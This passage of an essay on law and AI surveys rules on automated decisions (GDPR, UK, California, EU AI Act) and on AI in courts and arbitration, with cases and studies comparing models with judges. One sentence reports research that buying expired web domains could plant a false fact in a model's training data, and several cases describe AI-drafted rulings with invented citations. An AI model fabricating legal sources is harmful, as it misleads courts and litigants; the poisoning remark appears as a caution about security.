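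The appeal court was right to expect Uber to provide the evidence. The drivers could not know what happened in the Kraków office, so they could hardly have proved that the review was a formality. American litigants who suspect that an official merely signed a draft face nearly the same task.

An organisation that relies on human review should therefore record what reviewers saw, how long they spent and how often they changed the outcome. A low override rate may mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking its output.

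### The UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

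Under the Act, a British organisation also no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to automate a significant decision, unless the decision uses sensitive data. It must still have a lawful ground for using the data, and it must tell people about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and give them a way to contest the result. For an ordinary loan application, most of the protection therefore comes after a refusal and depends on the applicant asking for it.

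The California privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making on lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply. The regulations apply to businesses, so they don't cover a county benefits office.

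Technology substantially replaces a person's decision when a business uses its output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Consumers are entitled to notice before a business uses the technology on them and to information about how the technology reached the result. In many cases they can also opt out.

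An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by producing a score that became a key factor in it. The Californian agency dropped this part in 2025. If a lender's staff properly review each application but nearly always follow the score, the lender is now probably outside the Californian rules. In the EU, the credit agency that produced the score might be making automated decisions.

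| Rule | Starting point for a significant automated decision | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited without a necessary contract, an authorising law or explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to respond and contest, and an explanation |
| Directive 2016/680, Article 11 | Prohibited without an authorising law | At least human intervention |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed, with tighter limits on sensitive data | Information, a chance to respond and contest, and human intervention |
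| California | Allowed | Notice, information and in many cases an opt-out |

### The EU's proposed rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and technology. It would have rewritten Article 22 to state when organisations may take solely automated decisions, keeping the same three exceptions. Since the CJEU already treats the article as a prohibition with exceptions, this was partly a change of emphasis. The Commission also wanted to change the contract exception so that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

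That second change would matter a lot to lenders. A bank can almost always have an employee consider a loan application, so on a strict reading automation is seldom "necessary" for the contract. The European guidelines lean towards this reading, since under them automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would be as effective. Under the Commission's wording, the bank could automate refusals even if it had plenty of loan officers. The change would make little difference to a benefits office, which relies on a law rather than a contract.

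Member state governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the structure's apparent removal from an early compromise. In April the presidency explained in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that several delegations had asked for the removal. The presidency's text kept the prohibition with limited exceptions and still framed it as a right.

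Under the compromise of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), Article 22 would likewise give people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right would not apply if the processing is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent.

The Commission's idea about contracts is still in recital 38, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Under the recital, an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. A bank would thus compare programs with each other but would not have to compare them with a loan officer.

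Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the shift of reforms into recitals and regulators' guidance. Recitals can influence how courts interpret a law, but unlike its articles, they aren't binding. If this recital is adopted, the courts may have to decide how far it loosens the meaning of "necessary".

The governments had expected to agree their position in June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the item came off the agenda after a group of states led by Germany asked for more time. The governments reached agreement on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting. It mentions no change to Article 22, but the wording may still have changed since May.

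Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has its own position. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had none on 25 October. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), EU leaders called in March for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of 2026. The present Article 22 applies until both institutions adopt a new text. The May wording would probably leave the SCHUFA ruling intact too, because it keeps the words that the CJEU interpreted.

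## Rulings that only a judge or arbitrator may make

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a country authorise software to make significant decisions alone, provided the law contains safeguards. But for contested judgments, lawmakers and senior courts have mostly kept the ruling for a human judge.

Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges, and South Africa's gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided in a fair public hearing before a court. A program is neither a judge nor a court, so it could not decide the rent case even without a rule about AI. The German payment order does not conflict with these provisions because a statute gives it effect and the tenant can stop it by objecting.

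But these constitutions don't specify how much of the work a machine may do before a judge signs the ruling. A judge who signs a program's draft has formally given judgment, even without reading any of it. Most of the newer rules are meant to address this.

### What national rules keep for the judge

When a court uses AI, Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, a general statute on AI, reserves to the *magistrato* (a judge or prosecutor) every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. In the rent case, an Italian judge would have to decide whether the tenant wrote to the landlord about the heating, whether a cold flat entitles her to pay less, and what she owes. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI to organise court services, simplify judicial work and handle related administration. Until the EU's AI Act is fully in effect,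 any use of AI in the ordinary courts, including tests of new tools, also needs the ministry's authorisation.

Article 15 reserves only the decisions, not the work that leads up to them, and it contains no rule on drafting. It also sets no penalty or other consequence if a judge leaves one of these decisions to a program, so the losing party would have to appeal on ordinary grounds.

Spain has a more detailed rule on drafts, a royal decree-law of December 2023 that divides the courts' computer-generated acts into automated and assisted ones. An automated act needs no human in the individual case, and courts may use it only for routine steps and simple decisions that require no legal interpretation. Examples are numbering the pages of a file, issuing certified copies and declaring a judgment final. These limits resemble those on full automation in Germany's section 35a.

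In an assisted act, the system generates all or part of a draft that may support a ruling. The draft has no effect until the competent person, such as the judge, validates the final text and takes responsibility for it. The system may produce a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be able to change any part of it. For example, the system shouldn't draft a judgment in the rent case unless the Spanish judge wants one.

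A judge can validate a draft without reading it, so validation is still a formal test. The General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ), which governs Spanish judges, addressed this in Instruction 2/2026 of 28 January 2026. Judges may use AI only as a support tool, under human control that is "real, conscious, and effective", according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*. Systems may not decide cases, evaluate facts or evidence, or interpret and apply the law on their own. The Portugal Post (2026) adds that judges may use only applications that the justice administrations or the CGPJ have provided or cleared.

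*Boletín Inteligencia Artificial* (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), a bulletin from a Spanish judges' association, discusses what the Instruction has to prevent. Montalbán Losada, a judge, worries that assistance may turn into delegation without the judge noticing, and wants judges to remain the intellectual authors of their decisions. Piñeiro Vilas proposes adding "cognitive independence" to the traditional idea of judicial independence, so that a judge would have to be both free of outside pressure and able to form their own view.

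The CGPJ has already disciplined a judge who used ChatGPT to draft a judgment and forgot to delete the questions from the text. The case might never have arisen if the judge had deleted them. The official in charge of the disciplinary file proposed fifteen days' suspension and a fine of 501 euros, while the prosecutor's office saw no offence and wanted the case closed. The case ended in a fine of 1,000 euros, The Portugal Post reports.

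Quebec's 2026 guidelines bar judges from using AI even to draft their reasons. One argument for such a rule is that writing is part of deciding. A judge who has to explain in their own words why a tenant's letter makes no difference to the case may discover that it does. However, the rule also denies judges help with one of the slowest parts of their work. The National Center for State Courts, an American organisation that advises courts, is more permissive. Its four-level scheme, as described by the R Street Institute, a think tank, rates drafting opinions as a moderate risk, the same as legal research, and requires somebody to actively check the result. The only use it rules out altogether is automated decisions on matters such as imprisonment, family relations and health.

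Elsewhere the rules are usually shorter:

- **Philippines:** Under a Supreme Court framework of February 2026, courts may use only tools the Supreme Court has approved, must disclose their use, and may not make AI output the sole basis of a decision, according to the Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary*.
- **India:** The Kerala High Court told the state's district judges in 2025 not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment, and a Supreme Court judge likewise argued that AI should only assist judges in a speech covered in LiveLaw's *AI Should Assist Judges, Not Replace Human Decision-Making* (2026).
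- **China:** The Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may never decide in a judge's place, however advanced it becomes, and that judges may use its output only for reference.

The Philippine wording has the same weakness as the word "alone" in the French data protection law of 1978, because a judge who adopts a program's whole analysis and adds one consideration may comply. The Italian list is stricter. A judge who let a program decide which witness to believe would break it, even if the judge did everything else.

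In October 2026 the judiciary of England and Wales issued a statement allowing AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions, Scottish Legal News' *England* reports. Morocco's judicial council has limited judges to using AI for preparatory work, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le CSPJ encadre l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle par les juges* (1 December 2026).

The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, drafted its Opinion No. 29 on AI in the judicial process during 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Second meeting of the Working Group to draft the CCJE Opinion* (2026), the judges were due to examine and adopt it on 23–25 November. The opinion is best treated as a draft until the Council of Europe publishes an adopted text. Courts will not have to follow it even after it is adopted.

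### The AI Act regulates the tool

The articles of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulate AI tools. The provider of a high-risk tool (whoever develops it or puts it into service under their own name) must meet the duties the Act sets for that category. Recital 61 states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. Recitals aren't binding, though, and no article forbids a member state from letting a machine give judgment. That prohibition has to come from national law or from the right to a fair trial.

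Point 8(a) of Annex III to the Act covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts of a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that helping with either activity is enough, even if the tool doesn't recommend an outcome. The guidelines exclude tools for the parties' lawyers, because lawyers don't act on the court's behalf. They also say that a court-appointed expert may act on the court's behalf, so an AI system used to prepare the expert's report could be covered.

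Under the AI Act, a program that drafts judgments is high-risk no matter how carefully judges read the drafts, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that classification. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply to a decision that has had real human review.

Article 6(3) nevertheless exempts some tools that point 8(a) would otherwise cover. The provider has to show that the tool meets at least one of four conditions:

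- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that only prepares for an assessment.

The exemption exists because such tools are thought not to materially influence the outcome. The Commission reads its conditions narrowly. A list of the statutes on rent could count as preparatory, because it is general information, but a recommendation on a particular landlord's claim could not. A tool that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate or predict something about them, never qualifies for the exemption. So a program that predicts from a tenant's past whether she will pay in future would remain high-risk,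 even if its maker called the prediction preparatory.

The Commission's draft includes many examples from courts. The table gives the most useful ones.

| Tool used by a court | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching case law by keyword | Not high-risk | It retrieves sources without interpreting them |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk | It suggests how the law applies |
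| Sorting new claims by type | Exempt | The task is procedural or preparatory |
| Sorting claims and advising whether they are admissible | High-risk | It assesses the substance of a claim |
| Transcribing a hearing | Not high-risk | It only makes a record |
| Selecting the key arguments from the transcript | Possibly high-risk | It evaluates what is relevant |
| Building a timeline from the evidence | Not high-risk | It organises material without evaluating it |
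| Drafting judgments or orders for payment | High-risk | It comes very close to the decision |
| Polishing the style of a judge's draft | Exempt | The judge has already done the work |
| Checking a judge's draft for facts it doesn't address | Exempt | The judge has already done the work |

So in the rent case, a plain search for the law on heating defects probably isn't high-risk, but a tool that reads the file and picks the precedents is. The one-page summary probably is too if it selects the arguments that matter. The Commission's treatment of timelines is harder to defend, because it assumes that a tool can organise evidence without judging what is important. A program that reduces 140 pages to twenty dated events has to choose which events to include, and a timeline that omits the tenant's letter could mislead the judge as badly as a summary that omits it.

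The last two rows depend on whether the judge or the tool goes first. If the judge writes a draft and the tool then flags that it never mentions the letter, the tool may qualify for the exemption, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve the point. If the tool processes the file first and lists the facts for the judge to address, it probably doesn't qualify, even though the software might be almost identical.

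Providers can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a tool into harmless parts. One of the Commission's examples is a system for repetitive cases that groups similar claims, finds earlier decisions and suggests passages for the new decision. A system that only grouped claims would be exempt, but the Commission assesses this one as a whole and treats it as high-risk. The example closely resembles MAKI, the pilot in Lower Saxony.

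Classification depends on what the provider intends the tool for, which leaves a gap for general chatbots. A judge might paste the rent file into an ordinary chatbot and ask who should win. The chatbot's provider may never have intended that use. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is unclear whether a judge does that by typing a question. The Spanish rule on authorised tools addresses this situation more directly because it applies to the judge.

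Providers also decide themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, which gives them a reason to understate what a tool does. An authority can challenge that assessment later, but by then judges may have been using the tool for some time.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk duties for courts from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. European standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October they had published only one of the standards that providers can use to show they comply.

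The classification guidelines aren't final either, so their examples may change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and later extended the consultation to 23 July. It promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The guidelines won't be binding, but a provider who departs from them should expect to justify doing so to the authorities.

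### Who really decided the case?

Courts have begun to hear complaints that a judge relied too much on software. They can't decide these complaints by applying a rule about the software, because they have to look at what the particular judge did.

The best-known case began in 2013, when Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

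Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because the company kept its method secret, that a score based on groups of offenders denied him an individual sentence, and that the program improperly considered his sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It held that judges may consider a score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report must warn of the tool's limits, including concerns that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk. Loomis's sentence stood because the judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

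That test is easy to pass. A judge who has seen a high score can usually find other reasons in the criminal record for a severe sentence, and may believe the score made no difference.

Colombia's Constitutional Court has considered a judge's use of ChatGPT in a ruling. In January 2023 a labour judge in Cartagena heard an appeal about whether a health insurer had to waive fees for an autistic child's therapies. He upheld an earlier ruling for the child and included in his judgment ChatGPT's answers to legal questions, such as whether autistic children are exempt from these fees.

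In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court held that the judge had not violated the right to due process by using ChatGPT, because he had already reached and justified his decision when he consulted it. Replacing the judge with AI would have violated that right. The court still told judges to be open about their use of AI and to check its output, and it ordered the judiciary's administrative council to issue guidance. The order of events mattered, as it does under the AI Act's exemption for completed human work, but it is hard to verify because a judge who consults the chatbot first can still put the legal analysis first in the judgment.

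*The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes the South African case of *FJL v TGO* (July 2026), which began as a dispute over whether two children should move from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ruled for the mother, who wanted them to stay, and refused the father permission to appeal. The father then asked a higher court for permission. The acting judge ordered that the children not move in the meantime, and the father appealed against that order.

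Three judges sided with the mother, so the children stayed where they were for the time being. Justice Ingrid Opperman also examined eleven discrepancies in the acting judge's judgment, including wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a case that doesn't exist. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Under her test, the judgment would have violated the constitutional right to a hearing before a court if "the true decision-maker was a machine". She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, so it could investigate possible misconduct.

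Opperman's remarks about AI weren't needed to decide the appeal, so they carry less authority than a ruling would. They still help explain what a judgment is for. In her view, a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered opinion, and a process that hides where the conclusion came from cannot provide that.

In the United States, a litigant named Phillips tried to sue a Nevada state judge personally, alleging that she had handed her entire decision over to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports the result in *Phillips v. Parlade*, from August 2026. American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. The exceptions are acts that aren't judicial and acts completely outside the judge's jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied because a ruling made without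 any human judgment was not a judge's act.

The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, rejected both arguments. American courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether it is a normal part of a judge's work, took place in chambers, concerned a case before the judge, and was done in an official capacity. Issuing a decision in a pending case clearly qualifies. Navarro didn't decide whether the state judge had used AI or would have been allowed to. The ruling prevents a claim for damages, but it doesn't stop a litigant from appealing or a disciplinary body from investigating.

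Appeals and corrections are more promising. According to the R Street Institute, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey have withdrawn AI-assisted rulings after litigants pointed out that they contained invented quotations, misdescribed outcomes and allegations nobody had made. A litigant can prove errors like these from the text of the ruling, but would find it far harder to prove that a well-written ruling with accurate citations came from a machine.

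This problem is likely to grow as the tools improve. The South African judgment attracted suspicion because it cited an invented case, the Spanish judge left the prompts in the text, and the Colombian judge disclosed his use of ChatGPT. Better models make fewer mistakes, and a more careful judge would delete the prompts. Litigants can seldom question the judge, as the last of the *Morgan* cases confirmed. Enforcing the ban on delegation then depends mostly on the judge's honesty, or on a record of how the judge used the tool.

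### Arbitration and consent

Arbitrators get their power from the people in dispute. For example, a landlord and a business tenant can agree that a surveyor will settle any argument about repairs, and a court will normally enforce the surveyor's award. The parties can also agree on how the arbitrator works, including how much help the arbitrator may have. If they haven't agreed on this, the arbitrator has to decide the dispute personally, because the parties chose him or her to do it.

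South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal considered the limits of such help long before chatbots. The assistant in that case, Dario Milo, now works on AI disputes at a law firm and has given his own account of it. In 1999, as a trainee, he helped an arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, with a complex commercial dispute. Reynolds told him what he thought of the case and how to structure the award, and Milo wrote the first draft. Reynolds then reviewed and restructured the draft and made substantive changes. The losing company learned of Milo's role from the detailed bill and asked the courts to set the award aside, arguing that Reynolds had delegated his decision.

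The court upheld the award. The parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which clearly covered research and could include a first draft written under the arbitrator's direction. But an assistant may never take over the decision. The court's test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues."

This test would also work for software, by checking whether the arbitrator formed a view before anybody wrote a draft. Reynolds had, and he gave the assistant his conclusion. An arbitrator who uploads the file and asks a language model for an award instead gets the conclusion from the model. Careful editing may improve the text, but the arbitrator would still be starting from the model's answer.

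Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in 2026 over the arbitrator's use of AI. The award cited cases that don't exist, and Milo reports that the court treated the arbitrator as having effectively delegated the decision to the tool. The court went further than Opperman did on similar evidence. A false citation shows that nobody checked it, but it is weaker evidence that the AI decided the case, since an arbitrator could decide alone and then ask a chatbot for supporting cases. Still, there is a good case for holding arbitrators to a strict standard, because the losing party has usually given up the right to a full appeal.

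In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI Arbitrator" for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses, and it asks for consent in advance. The tool summarises both sides' submissions, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy. It then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises. Despite its name, the tool only supports the decision, because the award depends on the human arbitrator.

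The parties' check is a safeguard. If a summary of the rent case left out the letter about the heating, the tenant would notice, whereas a judge reading a private summary might never know the letter existed. But the parties don't check the reasoning in the draft award. They rely on the human arbitrator to do that, and the arbitrator could approve it without scrutinizing it.

Consent also has limits. In January 2026, California's Senate passed SB 574, a bill that would ban arbitrators from delegating decisions to AI, although the R Street Institute describes the ban as applying to judges. The bill still needed the state Assembly's approval and the governor's signature, so it should count as a proposal until it is confirmed to have become law.

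In the EU, point 8(a) also covers tools for arbitrators and other bodies that settle disputes out of court, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitral award normally does. An outcome that binds only one side, such as a trader in a consumer dispute, also counts, but a mediator's non-binding suggestion doesn't. Under 2025 changes to the EU directive on out-of-court consumer disputes, the body handling the dispute must tell both sides if it uses automated means in deciding, and either side can ask for a person to review the outcome. Unlike the AI Act, these rules also cover simple programs that aren't AI.

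French law is stricter and allows only a natural person to arbitrate a domestic case. If a French landlord and tenant agreed that the tenant would pay whatever sum a program named, they would probably have made a contract, not an arbitration agreement. If the tenant then refused to pay, the landlord would have no award to enforce and would have to sue her under the contract before a judge.

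## Why some decisions are kept from machines, and the case against

French law doesn't let a program arbitrate a domestic dispute, even if both sides want it to. Many legal systems also reserve contested judgments for judges without asking whether a program would decide them better. Supporters of these rules cite the harm mistakes cause, the need to handle unusual cases, the reasons behind a ruling, responsibility for it, and equality between the judge and the judged. Some of these arguments depend on what software does badly, so they need checking against what it can do now.

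### Judging machines by their results

The best-known defence of AI judges is *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh. Volokh proposes a contest in which a program and perhaps ten average judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of experts rates the opinions without knowing which ones the program wrote. If the program does at least as well as the average judge, Volokh would accept it as a judge. It needn't match the best judges, because the courts can't fill every post with them.

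The expert panel rates the opinions by how persuasive they are because, Volokh reasons, experts who find an opinion persuasive have in effect concluded that it is correct. A program would start by drafting opinions for a judge, and if judges regularly adopted its drafts, the courts could let it decide cases. Volokh would test fact-finding differently. He accepts that AI judges would probably require changes to American constitutions, and he considers hacking and exploitable glitches a major practical obstacle.

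Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai make a similar comparison for government agencies in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022). They point out that human decision-makers get tired, forget things, have prejudices and give in to groupthink. An agency should therefore compare a program with the officials it would replace, not with an ideal official, and automate only where the program would do demonstrably better.

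It is fair to compare programs with real people, but persuasiveness is a doubtful test. A good advocate can write a persuasive opinion for either side, and Hobbes distrusted advisers who won by eloquence. A program that was better at persuading than at law might win Volokh's contest. Experiments avoid this problem when the researchers know what the law requires.

### How models perform on judges' tasks

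Two such experiments repeat earlier studies of US federal judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 judges had decided. The original study varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which it treated as legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction. Posner and Saran ran the case 100 times on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier ruling supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did. Law students in a parallel study decided much as GPT-4o did.

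The earlier ruling wasn't binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the longest documents because the full texts didn't fit in its input.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute. A passenger was badly hurt in a car accident, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The accident happened in one of these states, and the driver and passenger both lived in the other. Judges had to choose which state's law applied. Half the versions of the case were set in a Wyoming court, which had to use the law of the place of the accident. The rest were set in South Dakota, where courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state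 where both people lived.

Each of the 61 judges had 50 minutes. GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions of the case 25 times and followed the law, as the designers defined it, in all 200 runs.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
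| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges probably did better than their score indicates. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's flexible standard requires a single answer, so some of the judges' "errors" there may have been lawful. That defence is much weaker under Wyoming's rule. When the rule required the cap and the injured passenger was the more sympathetic party, only a third of the judges applied the cap, although only a handful of judges decided each version of the case.

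Lawyers also rate AI's legal writing highly. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, 2026) reports a blind test in which sixteen American law professors compared answers to 40 questions about contract law. Over 2,918 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. The test resembles Volokh's contest, but the professors were rating short answers for students, and nobody's rights depended on the answers.

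Older results are much less favourable. In *CourtReasoner*, a 2025 test built from US court opinions, over 60% of the outputs of the leading models of the time contained invalid arguments, though this is no longer good evidence about the best models. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro grade legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models' grades agreed with each other far more than the human graders' did, but matched the human consensus only weakly. However, the human graders hardly had a consensus on how comprehensive the answers were. Such disagreement is also a problem for Volokh's contest, which relies on a panel of experts to recognise a good opinion.

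Together, the results make it hard to argue that current models can't apply a known rule to agreed facts. They show much less about trials, because in both experiments with judges the models were given the facts and didn't have to settle disputes such as whether a tenant really sent a letter about her heating.

### Grave mistakes

One argument for human judges is that some mistakes can't be undone. A court can return 1,800 euros to a tenant, but it can't give back two years spent in prison or a childhood spent with the wrong parent. Decisions with such consequences should go to whoever makes the fewest serious mistakes, so machines shouldn't make them if people make fewer.

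The argument's weak point is its assumption that people make fewer mistakes than software. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas, who opposes replacing judges with AI, cites a study of American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, so at least one of them must have been making grave mistakes in many cases. When the stakes are high, people need accurate decisions and a quick appeal, and software might provide both.

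Nobody has yet shown that it does so for decisions about liberty. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. One common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to someone who goes on to reoffend or miss court than to someone who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Six tools used before trial scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Comparisons with judges give mixed results and are difficult to make, partly because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done if released. Most of these tools use simple statistics and a few facts about the defendant, so little can be inferred from the results about language models.

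A faulty program also repeats its mistake in every court that uses it, whereas a bad judge harms only the people in one courtroom. Robodebt repeated its mistake with hundreds of thousands of people. An appeal to the same program would be useless. Somebody might also plant a mistake deliberately. A speaker on a panel covered in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* described research suggesting that $60 spent on expired web domains could be enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data. These are good reasons for caution now, but better security, testing and independent appeals could address these problems.

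### Cases that no rule foresaw

Legislators can't foresee every case, so a rule that is sensible in general will sometimes produce an injustice. To avoid that, someone has to notice a fact the rule doesn't mention and have the discretion to act on it. Lawyers call this use of discretion equity. A program can't exercise it if it can only apply the rules its designers gave it.

That is a fair description of the German payment order system, which has no field for a broken boiler, but not of language models. A model can read a letter explaining that an applicant missed a deadline because she was in hospital and point out that the rule's purpose doesn't fit her case, even if nobody programmed it to check for hospital stays.

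But a model that can identify an unusual fact may still not depart from a rule because of it. GPT-5 applied the damages cap whenever the law required it. The judges applied it in 31% of cases, though the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran think some judges may have found it unjust to deny a disfigured woman full compensation. They also tried changing GPT-4o's instructions but could not make it decide like the federal judges. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students apply the law in the same rigid way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

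It's debatable whether the judges' behaviour was a strength. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after the experiment, so the reluctant judges arguably anticipated the law. But that court ruled openly that the cap violated the right to a jury trial, and other courts can examine such a ruling. A judge who quietly picks Nebraska law to avoid the cap hides the real reason, so the losing driver can't contest it. Kant went further and called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard".

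Unusual cases therefore justify keeping people involved where the law lets officials depart from a rule, at least until tests show that models use this discretion well. The claim that software can't take in unexpected facts is not a sound reason for keeping people involved.

### The reasons behind a ruling

A ruling can agree with the law by luck. Tasioulas gives the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. Its answers were mostly right, but the snow didn't justify them. On this view, a litigant is entitled to a decision that the judge made because the law required it. A language model reaches its result through statistical patterns, and the reasons it prints may have played no part in producing that result. If so, its judgments would be unjustified even when they were correct.

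Two other opponents of AI judges make similar arguments. In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a judgment is binding partly because a human judge has written reasons specific to the case and can defend them. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that predictions from patterns in text, even accurate ones, don't rest on the kind of rationale that a valid judgment needs.

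Human judges often fall short of this standard too. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions, but Posner and Saran report that the judges never mentioned it in their written reasons. A judge may decide first and look for legal support afterwards, sometimes without realising it. Volokh accepts this from a program and asks only that its opinion give good reasons for the result, whether or not those reasons led to it.

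A litigant may reasonably want a judge's real reasons even if many judges don't give them, so the judges' failure doesn't show that the standard is wrong. But because of that failure, opponents of AI need evidence that people meet the standard more often than software does.

Software may even be easier to check than a judge. GPT-4.1 scored only 50% in the accident experiment because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Testing it only on South Dakota cases would not have revealed the error. The researchers found it by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the case. In the rent case, a lawyer could rerun the program without the tenant's letter to see whether the letter mattered. A judge who has read the letter can't decide the case again as if they hadn't.

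### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument against letting AI decide cases is that people who lose can expect somebody to take responsibility for the result. Taking responsibility requires being able to commit to applying the law and stand by a particular ruling. On this view, a program shouldn't decide cases because it can't commit to anything.

The usual answer is that an institution can take responsibility instead, as the department's Secretary does for automated pension refusals under Australia's deeming clause. A government can also pay compensation that an individual official might not be able to afford.

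Tasioulas accepts that people remain responsible for choosing and designing the system, but thinks this is a different kind of responsibility. The Secretary answers in general for a program that handles thousands of claims, whereas a judge answers to the individual tenant for the ruling in their case. Tasioulas thinks litigants value having a judge answer to them, even when they lose. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would herself prefer an algorithm but found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even though they knew a human might make more errors.

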